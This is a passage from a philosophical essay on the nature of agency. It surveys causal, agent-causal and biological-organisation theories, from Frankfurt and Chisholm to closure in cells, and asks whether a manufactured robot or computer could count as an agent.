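An action can also be caused in the right way when the agent does not seem fully behind it. In a 1971 article, Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug, his desire and his knowledge of how to take it guide his hands perfectly well. But Frankfurt thought that such a person could be a "passive bystander" to his own desire. A willing addict, by contrast, wants to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt distinguished the two by their second-order desires, which are desires about their other desires.

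Most readers have taken Frankfurt's theory to be about free will or autonomy. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, argues that it works better as a theory of agency, because Frankfurt understood a lack of freedom as a kind of passivity. On either reading, it is unclear why a second-order desire should represent the person better than a first-order one. An addict might see his wish to be clean as a relic of his upbringing and want to be rid of it. If we then ask for a third-order desire, we start a regress. Baril avoids this by requiring only that the agent be disposed to endorse the motive, whether or not he ever does.

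Michael Bratman tries to explain the agent's own part in action through plans. Davidson had written in 1963 that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to any state of the person, but he changed his mind after thinking about people who intend to do something and never begin, such as a man who never picks up a plank for the squirrel house he intends to build. Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are states in their own right, which organise our reasoning and conduct over time. He later added "self-governing policies" about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone might have a policy of giving her anger no weight when she answers letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks such policies can represent the agent's own standpoint partly because they help to hold her identity together over time. This gives them a better claim to represent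 her than a passing second-order wish has, although she can still reconsider them.

David Velleman thought an account of action needed something that the agent could not disown. In a 1992 paper, he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His replies become sharper and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had grown, without his noticing, into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharper. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused the remarks, but he may feel that the remarks came from his resentment rather than from him.

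Velleman's solution was a desire to act in accordance with reasons. We can stand back from any other motive and ask whether there is good reason to act on it, but in asking we are already exercising this desire. Velleman thinks that when this desire adds its force to the motives that reasons favour, it does what we ordinarily describe the agent as doing. Velleman (2014) develops the related idea that action has a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such.

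Alfred Mele objects that desires do not deliberate or decide, so no desire can be the agent. He also thinks the person does take part in cases like the quarrel, though in a defective way. This seems right, because Velleman would owe his friend an apology for what he himself did. Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks we should not look for an agent among the workings of a mind at all.

Steward's cat gives a further reason to doubt that these refinements can complete a theory of agency. She has no policies about her desires and probably no interest in acting in accordance with reasons, but she does seem to choose between her bowls. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* argues that Bratman's and Velleman's additions cannot help unless the causal theory has already explained the more basic power to move oneself. If it has, their accounts describe how reflective people govern themselves,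 which an agent need not be able to do.

### A machine with the right states

Even if someone spelled out the right way, two questions about mental states would remain. The first is what gives a state its content, such as what makes a pattern of activity in a cat's brain a belief that there is food in the left-hand bowl. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would mean that the cat does not act intentionally at all. Others attribute beliefs and desires to animals whenever these best explain their behaviour. Kim Sterelny has pointed out that this can be hard to judge, since a simple drive may explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire does. The second question is how the content of a state can make a difference to what the body does, which is the problem of mental causation.

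Neither question is specifically about agency. On the causal theory, being able to act consists in having the right functional organisation, in which states such as beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. A machine could in principle be organised like this. If the guard robot believed that a stranger was at the door and wanted to keep strangers out, and these states guided its wheels in the right way, rolling into the doorway would be its action, even though a firm had built it.

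Whether the robot has the right mental states depends on what those states are. Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and the robot might well pass that test. Most causal theorists also require that the system actually have internal states with the appropriate content. The causal theory of action does not itself require language, an evolutionary history or a living body, though a theory of content might turn out to require one of them.

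## The view that agents are basic causes

Critics of the causal theory complain that it leaves out the person performing the action. When the woman at the meeting votes, her desire that the motion pass and her belief about raising her arm cause an intention, and the intention makes the arm go up. If nothing more is involved, she seems to be only the place where these events happen. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. Some of them conclude that the woman herself is a cause, and that no events inside her can take her place as the cause.

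### Where the agent goes missing

Thomas Nagel thought that agents disappear when we look at them from outside. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that when we try to see our own actions as part of the natural world, we find events that have other events as causes or no cause at all, and neither kind looks like something a person does. Yet we cannot stop believing that we act. Nagel had no theory to reconcile the two standpoints. In his review of the book, *A Passion for the Beyond*, Bernard Williams notes that Nagel waits until the end of his chapter on free will to say that "nothing approaching the truth has yet been said on this subject", where other philosophers might have said it at the beginning.

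Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and actions*, instead blames the view that only events and states can be causes. On that view a person cannot be a cause, and adding Bratman's policies to the list of states will not help. Hornsby accepts that actions are events and that people cause things, but she does not think that people also cause their own actions. If the woman's raising her arm is her making it go up, the woman does not have to cause the raising as well.

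Causal theorists usually reply that they can bring the agent back by describing her psychology more fully, including how she deliberates and guides her movements. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, calls this the weak reading of the problem. On the strong reading, adding psychological detail doesn't help as long as all the causes are events. Markus Schlosser complained in 2010 that nobody had produced an argument for the strong reading. His complaint seems fair in the case of Melden, who simply asserted that desires can explain only "further happenings, not actions performed by agents".

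One possible argument appeals to what acting feels like. Terry Horgan observes that when you raise your arm and clench your fist, you experience yourself as moving them. You do not feel a wish arise and then push your arm up. But Horgan doubts that this refutes the causal theory, and Hu agrees. Heat does not feel like the motion of molecules, but it does not feel like anything incompatible with molecular motion either, so physicists could discover that it is molecular motion. Similarly, we may not notice the events that cause our movements, but that does not mean we experience our movements as lacking such causes.

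Derk Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, gives a more precise argument, aimed only at philosophers who think that free decisions are caused solely by events that do not determine them. In an example from Robert Kane, a businesswoman on her way to work sees an assault. Her moral reasons for stopping to help are exactly as strong as her selfish reasons for hurrying on. The events leading up to her decision make both outcomes equally likely, so they do not settle which one occurs. If only events can be causes, nothing else can settle it, including her. By "settling" Pereboom means determining which action occurs and making the difference as to which occurs, and he thinks that moral responsibility depends on this kind of control.

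Mark Balaguer replies with the case of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. If God rolled back the universe and replayed the decision a hundred times, Ralph would choose each option about fifty times. Balaguer points out that Ralph does the choosing every time, and he thinks nobody whose reasons are tied could have more control. Pereboom answers that Balaguer may say "Ralph chooses" but must also say which events make this true, and that the only candidates are the tied desires and beliefs. The desire Velleman posits, to act in accordance with reasons, cannot help Ralph either, because it favours neither option.

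This argument is much less of a threat to the causal theory of action as a whole. As Pereboom admits, a determinist can say that reasons hardly ever tie, and that when they do, people may rely on something in their heads that works like a roll of a die. The woman who votes is not torn between two options, so the argument does not show that Davidson left anything out of his account of her.

### The power to act

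Agent causation is much older than this debate. Thomas Reid's 1788 essay *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* starts from the principle that every change must have a cause with the power to produce it. If a thing produces a change in itself, it has "active power" and acts. If something else changes it, it is passive, and the active power belongs to whatever changes it. Action is the exertion of this power. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, having active power means that it is up to the agent whether to produce an action or refrain from it.

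Reid argues that a decision, like any effect, must have been caused by something with the power to produce it. If the person who decides is the cause, she is free and the decision is her own. If another being caused it, even through instruments, it is that being's deed and not hers.

Reid traced the main objection to Thomas Hobbes. If freedom is the power to do as we will, then freedom over our own will must be the power to will something if we will to will it. That second act of will would need a third, and so on forever. Reid answered that this argument assumes a definition of freedom he rejected. He held that a person causes her decision directly, without an earlier act of will, so the series never starts.

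Reid thought that only a being with will and understanding could have active power in the strict sense, which excludes lifeless matter. He was unsure how much liberty animals have, but as far as he could tell, their voluntary actions always follow whichever appetite or habit is strongest at the time. If so, Steward's cat goes to whichever bowl attracts her more and has no further control over the choice.

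### The man who moves the staff

Roderick Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, revived this view by arguing that no other view leaves room for responsibility. Suppose one man shoots another. If he is responsible, it was up to him whether to fire. If earlier events caused him to fire, he could not have done otherwise. According to Chisholm, this is true whether those events were a hypnotist's commands or the man's own beliefs and desires. If a flood of desire makes a weak-willed man give in, he is no more responsible than a badly built dam that breaks in a flood of water. But if nothing caused him to fire, nobody is responsible. Chisholm concluded that the man himself, rather than any event, must have caused part of the action.

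Chisholm illustrated this with an example from Aristotle, in which a man pushes a stone with a staff in his hand. The man's muscles and brain move his hand, the hand's motion causes the staff's motion, and the staff's motion causes the stone's. Chisholm used the medieval term "transeunt" for this causation of one event by another. But he held that the man himself, rather than another event, causes at least one event in the series, presumably one in the brain. He called this "immanent" causation, which philosophers now call agent causation.

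Chisholm's view that the man causes something in his brain may seem odd, since the man does nothing to his brain and may not even know that he has one. Chisholm replied that we make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. When the man picks up the staff, he also stirs the air and shifts a shadow, perhaps without noticing. The brain event is similar, except that it helps cause the staff's movement instead of resulting from it.

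This is original causation on the strict reading. Chisholm wrote that each of us has "a prerogative which some would attribute only to God", because each of us is a prime mover unmoved. The writers who compared animals to clocks had reserved that role for the clockmaker. Chisholm accepted the consequence that no law connects a person's beliefs and desires with everything she will do, and so, in one strict sense, there can be no science of man.

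Chisholm's argument has a gap. He assumed that either events make an action inevitable or it has no cause at all. But events may be able to cause something without making it inevitable, as smoking causes cancer in only some smokers. Kane thinks free decisions have causes of this kind. To rule them out, Chisholm would need something like Pereboom's argument about tied reasons.

### Causation by substances

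More recent defenders have tried to make agent causation less mysterious by treating it as the power of a substance, meaning a thing that lasts through changes, such as a person or a lump of sugar. A substance in this sense need not be anything like Descartes's soul. In *Persons and Causes* (2000), Timothy O'Connor holds that people have the power to form intentions, which belongs to the whole person. He thinks this power emerges from the organisation of the body but is more than the sum of what the parts can do. A person's reasons influence how she uses it. In his later work, O'Connor suggests that reasons make some decisions more likely than others, although only the person produces the decision. This brings his view closer to ordinary psychology than Chisholm's, since we can often predict what someone with strong reasons will do.

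E. J. Lowe went further in his 2008 book *Personal Agency*, arguing that all causation is fundamentally by substances. On his view, when we say that an explosion caused a bridge to collapse, we mean that a bomb destroyed the bridge by exploding. The bomb has the power to destroy things, and the explosion is just its exercise of that power. If Lowe is right, causation by agents is not the only kind that doesn't reduce to causation by events, and anyone who believes that water dissolves sugar already believes in causation by substances.

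The difficulty is that water now looks as much like an agent as a person does. *Agents and their actions* accepts something close to this, since it defends the view that agency involves an agent's causing an event and that there are inanimate agents. Lowe wanted to distinguish people from water. Water dissolves sugar whenever someone stirs the sugar in, and it cannot refrain. He thought the will is a power that nothing has to trigger, like a radium atom's power to decay, but one that we use in the light of reasons. If so, people differ from water in the kind of power they have. The claim that agents are substances does not identify that difference, and Lowe could be wrong about the will even if he is right about causation.

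### What animals settle

Reid and Chisholm were mainly interested in people who might deserve praise or blame. In her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward extends the strict view of agency to many animals. Melanie Challenger, writing for the John Templeton Foundation, cites Steward's complaint about the "over-mentalization" of agency, philosophers' habit of treating agency as something found only in minds like ours. Steward thinks that to act is to settle something that was open until then, such as whether a cat's paw moves now or a second later. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before the cat's birth had already settled when the paw would move. Steward therefore holds that determinism would rule out agency itself, not just moral responsibility. Since animals evidently move themselves, she concludes that determinism is false.

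Whether the laws of physics are deterministic seems to be a question for physicists, so it would be surprising if we could learn the answer from a cat. Nobody can put the same cat in exactly the same state twice to see whether she does the same thing. Steward's conclusion follows from her premises, so a determinist has to say that cats settle things only in some weaker sense. Pereboom suggests that an agent's reasons can make a difference to what she does even in a deterministic world, because it is often true that she would have acted differently if her reasons had been different.

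Steward would reply that this is not enough, because what potassium does in water also depends on its state, and we do not think that potassium settles anything. But if physicists established that determinism is true, Steward would have to say that no cat had ever moved itself, whereas most of us would probably say that we had learned something unexpected about how cats move themselves. If so, our ordinary notion of an animal's agency does not depend on the openness that Steward finds in it, although her reason for thinking that such openness would matter may still be good.

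### Why it happened then

C. D. Broad raised a simple objection in his 1934 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. The woman at the meeting sat for an hour before she raised her arm. If she is the whole cause of the event that started the movement, then that cause was present throughout the hour and cannot explain why her arm rose when it did. An event can explain the timing more easily, because events happen at particular times. We might say that her arm rose when it did because the chair had just called for a show of hands. That call is an event, and it seems to be at least part of the cause.

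An agent-causal theorist can grant that the chair's call matters, because it gave the woman an opportunity and a reason to use a power she already had. The call explains roughly when she raised her arm, but not why she raised it at that exact moment rather than half a second later. A theorist who thinks that events cause undetermined decisions cannot explain this either. A radium atom may last for centuries and then decay without anything triggering it. If we do not demand an explanation of the exact moment of decay, it is hard to see why we should demand that O'Connor explain the exact moment of the woman's action.

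The objection does more damage to Chisholm. A stone may lie on a hillside for years before it breaks a window, but it breaks the window by hitting it at a particular time. Chisholm says that the man causes an event in his brain without doing anything to cause it, so nothing in his account corresponds to the stone's hitting the window. O'Connor says that the man's reasons make some decisions more likely than others, but Chisholm does not give reasons this role.

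Chisholm saw that this might make agent causation look empty. If the man does nothing to cause the event in his brain, what is the difference between his causing it and its just happening? Chisholm answered that in one case the man caused it and in the other he did not. He added that event causation faces the same problem. When we say that B caused A, we mean more than that B happened and then A happened, but we cannot say what more we mean, except that B caused A.

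This is a better answer to someone who wants a definition than to someone who wants evidence. We may be unable to define causation, but we can test whether oxygen helps a match burn by removing the oxygen and trying again. We have no comparable way to tell a brain event that a person caused from one that nothing caused, so Scialabba could still object that agency is superfluous. By 1995, Chisholm had changed his mind and regarded agent causation as a special kind of event causation.

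Another objection concerns luck. Suppose the businesswoman stops to help, but in another world with exactly the same history up to the moment she decides, she drives on. Alfred Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji argue that if nothing about her before that moment accounts for the difference, it is just luck that she stopped. Defenders of agent causation reply that the two worlds differ in how she used her power, and that control consists in using that power. Pereboom finds this convincing, though he acknowledges that Randolph Clarke does not.

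The reply explains where her control lies, but not why she used it to stop, since she had all the same reasons in the world where she drove on. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to blame her for driving on. It matters less to whether she acted at all, because she did something in both worlds, even if it was a matter of luck which thing she did.

### Laws and quantum chance

Pereboom thinks agent causation would solve the problem of tied reasons, but he doubts that anyone has the power it requires, because of how the physical world works. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a decision that they do not determine will lead to movements in the brain that break those laws, unless every free decision happens to match what the laws predict.

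Probabilistic laws do not remove the difficulty. Suppose the physical part of a certain kind of action has a 0.32 probability of occurring. Over many cases, we should expect it to occur about 32 per cent of the time. If people settle by their own free choices whether it occurs, there seems to be no reason for them to choose it so close to 32 per cent of the time. Pereboom calls this a "wild coincidence". O'Connor might answer that the probability already reflects how strongly people's reasons incline them to act, so the match is not a coincidence. But then persons as wholes must affect what the matter in their brains is likely to do, which is a form of downward causation.

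Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin avoid the conflict by treating agent causation as compatible with determinism. On their view, a person causes her action as a substance, even though factors beyond her control determine that she will cause it. Pereboom, who doubts that we have the free will that moral responsibility requires, is open to this as an account of agency. It gives the person herself a causal role, but she is the source of her action only on the looser reading. Chisholm would have thought her no more responsible than the dam. It is also unclear how such a world would differ from the one Davidson describes, in which her beliefs and desires determine the same movements.

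The appeal to chance in physics goes back at least to Lucretius, who followed Epicurus in explaining free action by an unpredictable swerve in the paths of atoms. Quantum indeterminacy might similarly leave a brain's behavior undetermined. This would remove an obstacle to agent causation on the strict reading, but it would not show that the agent determines what happens.

Some scientists and philosophers have proposed that agency or consciousness is a quantum process. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that quantum processes alone cannot account for agency. They consider a system that evolves according to quantum laws without collapse or decoherence. In collapse, one definite outcome replaces several possible ones. In decoherence, contact with the surroundings makes quantum systems behave in familiar ways. They require an agent to form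 a model of its surroundings, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one.

One of their examples is a person deciding whether to walk to campus. She puts the chance of rain at 0.8, values the exercise at +5, and values getting wet at −10. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it does not, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus scores higher, she should take the bus. To compare the two, she has to imagine each action starting from the same picture of the world, so she needs copies of that picture.

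According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, but a system could still make imperfect copies. Physicists measure a copy's closeness to the original by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy. For the simplest quantum systems, picking a state at random gives an average fidelity of 1/2. The best method of making M equally good copies from one original gives each a fidelity of (2M + 1)/(3M). This is 5/6 for two copies and falls toward 2/3 as the number of copies grows, so the more options the system considers, the worse its copies become.

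Even a supply of perfect copies would not be enough. Quantum evolution is linear, so any operation on a superposition, or combination, of several states acts on each state separately and adds the results. Adlam and colleagues prove that no such operation can compare the imagined outcomes and reliably carry out the best one. They also tested four small quantum circuits on 26 states, and the circuits reached the desired state with an average fidelity of only about 2/3. A circuit could do much better if it were designed for surroundings that are always in one of a fixed set of distinguishable states, as a coin comes up heads or tails, but it would then be using information as an ordinary computer does.

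This result does not refute agent causation, because Adlam and colleagues leave open whether agents are deterministic, and a brain may contain both quantum and classical processes. It also applies only to agents that form models and compare options, which may exclude some of the animals Steward has in mind. The result is more of a problem for Kane, who thinks that many small chance events influence a difficult decision while the person is still struggling with it. Adlam and colleagues ask how someone in a superposition of intending one thing and intending another could stop to consider a third. Kane could say that chance enters only at the end, after the businesswoman has compared her options. But then a quantum event breaks the tie, and she seems to have no more control than if she had thrown a die.

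### Whether someone could make such an agent

This view allows a made thing to be an agent. Reid believed that human beings were made, since he wrote that a man's power over his will "is given by his Maker", who can enlarge it or take it away. Agency depends on who exercises the power. If the security firm causes the guard robot's decisions through the robot's circuits, then on Reid's principle those decisions are the firm's deeds. The robot would be an agent only if the firm gave it a power to decide and the robot itself exercised that power.

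O'Connor's version may seem more encouraging to an engineer. If the power to act emerges when matter is organised in the right way, it should make no difference whether an embryo or a factory organised it. Some followers of Aristotle would object that artifacts are collections of parts and not true substances, but this needs a separate argument about what a substance is. The practical difficulty is that nobody has said which organisation is the right one. An engineer could connect the robot's wheels to a Geiger counter, so that nothing in the past settled whether it would roll into the doorway, but this would make its movement random without giving it control. Even if she built a robot that was a basic cause, on Chisholm's account she would have no way to find out, because the events in its circuits would look the same whether the robot had caused the first of them or that event had just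 happened.

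## The view that living organisation is the source of action

O'Connor thinks that the power to act emerges when matter has the right organisation, but he does not say what that organisation is. Some biologists and philosophers answer that it is the organisation of a living thing. The parts that keep a living cell going also continually rebuild each other. On this view, a bacterium is the source of its swimming because it builds and maintains the machinery that controls the swimming. This does not require an uncaused cause of the kind Chisholm believed in, since everything in the cell has earlier causes. But the cell's machinery is produced and maintained mostly by more of the cell's machinery, whereas the guard robot's is produced and maintained by the security firm.

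### Kant's watch and Kant's tree

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In section 65 Kant compares an organism with a watch. The parts of a watch exist for one another, since a wheel would be useless without a spring to drive it, but they do not produce one another as the parts of an organism do. A watch also does not replace its lost parts or make new watches. Kant's example of an organism is a tree, which grows by turning nutrients into its own kind of matter and produces leaves that keep it alive.

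Kant called organisms natural purposes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains his two requirements for a natural purpose. Its parts must depend on their relation to the whole, as the parts of a watch do. Unlike the parts of a watch, they must also form a whole by being "reciprocally cause and effect of their form".

Kant could see no way for a whole to determine its parts except through somebody's idea of the whole, as when a watchmaker works from a plan, and he thought that natural science could explain a whole only by its parts and the laws of motion. He therefore recommended studying organisms as if they had purposes, as a rule for research, without concluding that they really have them. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain how a blade of grass comes to be.

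Kant's modern followers think he gave up too soon because he was still thinking of artifacts. They argue that a tree can determine what its leaves are like without having an idea of itself, because it makes the leaves and would soon die without them.

### How organisms differ from machines

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson has developed Kant's contrast in detail. In *Organisms* (2013), he grants that organisms and machines both obey physical laws, turn energy into work, and have different parts that work together toward an end. But a machine's purposiveness is extrinsic, whereas an organism's is intrinsic, because what it does serves to maintain its own organisation.

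Nicholson derives other differences from this one. An elephant's heart has the function of pumping blood because this is good for the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to work, but that matters only because somebody wants a cool room. He concludes that a machine has a function as a whole, whereas in an organism only the parts have functions.

The parts of an organism also depend on the whole for their properties. In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser bred newts with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets, which changed the size of their cells. In a normal newt embryo, which has two sets, three to five cells form the ring of a certain kidney duct. Embryos with one set had smaller cells and used five to eight. Embryos with five sets had huge cells and used only one to three, which had to bend round to close the ring. The duct was about the same size every time, whereas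 a wall would not adjust itself if its bricks were twice the usual size.

Nicholson denies that feedback machines such as homing torpedoes are counterexamples. A torpedo seems to pursue its target, but he argues that such behaviour is only evidence of purpose and does not constitute it. In the eighteenth century Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later appeared to excrete it, and some physiologists took the duck seriously in their debates about digestion. After his death, investigators found that the grain never reached the tail, which was loaded with fake droppings before each show. Nicholson thinks a torpedo similarly imitates purpose without the organisation that produces it in animals. Like Jonas, he points out that a torpedo's activity does nothing to preserve the torpedo.

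An organism's constant replacement of its matter is one of the less important differences, because a waterfall also constantly replaces its water but does not act. The argument depends mainly on self-production, which needs a more exact definition, because a candle flame also helps to keep itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it.

### Closing the circle

In 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio proposed such a definition, which Mossio also developed with Alvaro Moreno in a book published that year. They distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint alters a process but remains unchanged while the process takes place. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end. Blood vessels also constrain the flow of blood in this sense.

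Constraints do not last forever. Over a few seconds an enzyme is a constraint, but over hours or days it wears out, and the cell has to make another. On that longer timescale the enzyme is the product of a process, and this process needs constraints of its own, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. They wear out too. A set of constraints achieves closure if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its production or repair, and at least one other depends on it. In a much simplified cell, the dependence runs like this:

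membrane keeps enzymes and ribosomes together → enzymes supply energy and materials → ribosomes build new enzymes → enzymes build new membrane → membrane keeps enzymes and ribosomes together

The cell is physically open, because energy and matter pass through it from outside. Closure concerns only the parts that channel them. A flame lacks closure because it has no set of distinct parts that make and repair one another.

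The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had reached a similar idea in the 1950s by another route. Aristotle called whatever brings about a change its efficient cause. A sculptor is the efficient cause of a statue, and marble is its material cause. In a car factory, robots are efficient causes of the cars, but something outside the factory made the robots. Rosen asked what would happen if nothing outside made them. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains that a system is closed to efficient causation when every efficient cause in it is produced and maintained by other processes within the system.

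Rosen's model begins with metabolism, which turns food into products. Catalysts make this happen, and a repair system uses some of the products to replace the catalysts. But something must also replace the repair system, and if that takes a second repair system, the second needs a third, and so on. Rosen showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, the products of metabolism can replace the repair system themselves, so no further system is needed and the regress ends. Reid stopped a similar regress, of acts of will, by holding that a person causes a decision directly.

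A cell's genome helps to build the machinery that reads it, so genes also depend on the organisation they help to produce. Mayr thought that a genetic program explained the goal-directedness of organisms, but a program needs something to run it. Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, calls the idea of a genetic program incoherent because it borrows the division between software and hardware from computers, which people assemble.

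According to Mossio and his colleague Leonardo Bich, closure gives organisms a goal in a sense that science can accept. The organisation's activity is one of the conditions for its own existence, so its goal is to exist. This goal also provides a standard of success that nobody had to set. The same laws of physics apply to a healthy chick and to one that cannot survive, but a chick whose heart fails has failed by this standard.

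If an organism's goal is to go on existing, it is hard to see why a tadpole should dismantle its own gills and tail. Bich and Derek Skillings reply that a tadpole has to keep itself alive at every stage, and that its regulatory systems switch it from one way of doing so to another. They deny that becoming a frog is its goal. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* concludes that closure must hold at every moment, although nothing in particular need survive from one moment to the next. This seems right about frogs, but it leaves the goal with much less content, because the tadpole maintains only an unbroken series of ways of staying alive, and not its form or any of its functions.

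Closure makes a cell an original cause only in the looser sense, because the cell came from a parent cell and earlier events may have determined everything that has happened in it since.

### The bacterium as a test

A cell could maintain itself without doing anything we would call acting. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity as three conditions for agency. A bacterium that swims toward sugar is a good test, because few people would say it has beliefs or intentions.

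Individuality means that the system itself sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. Farnsworth, in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that "internal control" has no real meaning without a causal boundary. The bacterium builds its membrane and controls much of what crosses it. The guard robot has a casing, but its owners decide whether the camera on the wall or the charger in the corner is part of the robot.

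Asymmetry means that the system is the active source of some of its interactions with its surroundings. The water and the bacterium push each other, so both are causes in the ordinary sense. But the bacterium uses its own energy to turn its flagella, the long filaments that drive it. It also times its tumbles by comparing the current sugar level around it with the level a few seconds earlier. The robot seems to meet this condition too, since it has a battery and motors and adjusts its course to what its camera detects.

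Normativity means that the system's activity can go well or badly by the system's own standards. More sugar is better for the bacterium because it needs energy to keep rebuilding itself. Letting a stranger in is bad for the firm's customer, but it makes no difference to the robot.

One complication is that a bacterium's receptors respond to the shape of a molecule, not to its value as food. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *Escherichia coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can hardly use and ignores others that feed it well. A defender of the three conditions can reply that a bacterium chasing a useless chemical is making a mistake, and that only something with standards can make one. But the part that steers then responds no more to the bacterium's survival than the robot's camera does to the customer's safety, though the mistake is still the bacterium's own because the same cell will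 starve.

### Agent causation without a mystery

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, use this kind of biology to defend a claim similar to one of O'Connor's, that a whole organism can cause things in a way that does not reduce to what its parts do. They think three arguments have made this look impossible. The first is that the smallest physical constituents fix everything, so there is nothing left for the organism to cause. The second is that the real cause of what an organism does is some part or state inside it, such as a desire. The third is that the real cause is its surroundings.

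They answer with eight conditions, which they treat as matters of degree. The system must be physically distinct from its surroundings, persist, and be active even without a stimulus. Its parts must work as an integrated whole. Its smallest physical details must not fully determine what happens next, and different arrangements of those details must be able to do the same job. Its past must shape how it responds now, and things must be able to go well or badly for the system as a whole.

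Defenders of this view have good evidence that organisms are active from within. Brain scans suggest that task-specific activity is typically only 1–2 per cent of the background activity in the same region. Almost all animals also have central pattern generators, circuits that produce rhythms for walking, swimming or flying without rhythmic input. This evidence counts against the idea that organisms merely respond to their surroundings. It gives less support to the claim that the whole organism is the cause, because a lamprey's spinal cord can still produce the rhythm of swimming after it is removed from the fish.

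They also require openness at the smallest scale, and they regard every condition as necessary, so if physics turned out to be deterministic, nothing would be an agent. Closure had seemed to avoid this problem. Someone who accepts the looser reading of original causation can leave out the openness condition.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think that integration is not enough. If we trace an arm's movement back to the muscles, the motor neurons and the motor cortex, we find no obvious point where the act began. Causal circles do not solve this problem, because they occur throughout nature. Saying that the whole brain did it does not help either. A room's average temperature cannot change unless its molecules move differently, so we cannot change the temperature first and the molecules' motion afterwards. Any property of the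 whole that depends on the parts in this way seems unable to act on them.

Ohmura and colleagues' solution is a system with two sets of laws. It has several large-scale quantities, each of which depends on the parts, and a rule that combines them into a target. Feedback then moves the parts until they meet the target. Ohmura and colleagues argue that the rule can change over time according to its own laws, which the state of the parts does not determine, and they give these laws the role of the "I". But in any actual brain or robot, something physical would have to store the current rule, so the rule would still depend on something physical, even though it may be independent of the parts it controls.

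They treat starting an act as a separate problem from making one's own boundary, so a robot could have an organisation like this without repairing itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson disagree, because they think biological agency grows out of closure. On their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It becomes an agent only when its organisation also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. In their mathematics, each process in a cell has its own timescale. An enzyme works on one timescale and decays on another, so a cell must begin to replace its parts before it runs out of them. They see this as a simple form of anticipation, since the cell's present activity depends on what it will need.

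### Why present computers fall short

Some researchers, including the biologist Johannes Jaeger, think that agency separates living things from computers. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that a machine's goals come from outside it, whereas an organism must set its own because it will die if it stops maintaining itself. They also argue that nothing can be relevant to a system if nothing is good or bad for it.

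Jaeger and colleagues also think this affects what a computer can do. An animal lives in what they call a "large world", where any number of things might matter and most signs are ambiguous. Before it can solve a problem, it has to find out what the problem is. An algorithm, a finite set of instructions for handling symbols, works in a "small world", where formal rules already define the possibilities. The guard robot compares faces with a list because its programmers decided that faces matter. If the building caught fire, it might go on comparing faces while the cat ran for the stairs. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the problem of relevance never arises for an algorithm, and that no algorithm could fully capture how an organism solves it, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it finds keep changing one another.

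This second argument is weaker than the first. It is meant to be consistent with an algorithm solving problems that its rules cover implicitly, but it is difficult to say what rules cover implicitly. Bongard and Levin (2021) note in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* that robots trained or evolved by computer often do what their engineers asked in ways the engineers did not expect. If the rules allowed for this all along, then the laws of chemistry may, in the same sense, allow for everything a cat does. The remaining claim, that the robot does not care about the fire, follows from its having nothing at stake, not from its running a program.

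If agency requires self-production, present computers are not agents, because they do not make their own chips or find their own electricity. This does not rule out a manufactured agent. Nicholson regards natural origin as unimportant, and says that if biologists built a living system from scratch, it would act on its own behalf. When he wrote, the closest anyone had come was to put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing cell, which already had the relevant organisation. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that closure does not depend on a particular material, and say even a nonliving system could count as an agent if its organisation were comparable.

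Rosen argued that no computer could fully simulate a system closed to efficient causation, so no machine could be such a system. But in 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that his central proof was wrong. Jaeger's claim is about algorithms and the machines that run them, so it would not rule out an artificial cell made of chemicals.

### Outdated machines and frog cells

Bongard and Levin accept that living things are remarkable and that molecular biology alone cannot explain them, but they argue that critics compare organisms with the machines of an earlier age. People used to assume that machines were predictable, designed by humans, and limited to one fixed job. Engineers now use evolutionary algorithms, which generate random designs, score them, and replace the worst with altered copies of the best. They have also built machines that print and assemble most of their own parts,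 and neural networks whose behaviour nobody can explain by inspecting single connections. Bongard and Levin admit that life still differs in that cells, organs and whole animals each pursue their own goals, while few machines work this way. They see no deep reason why machines could not.

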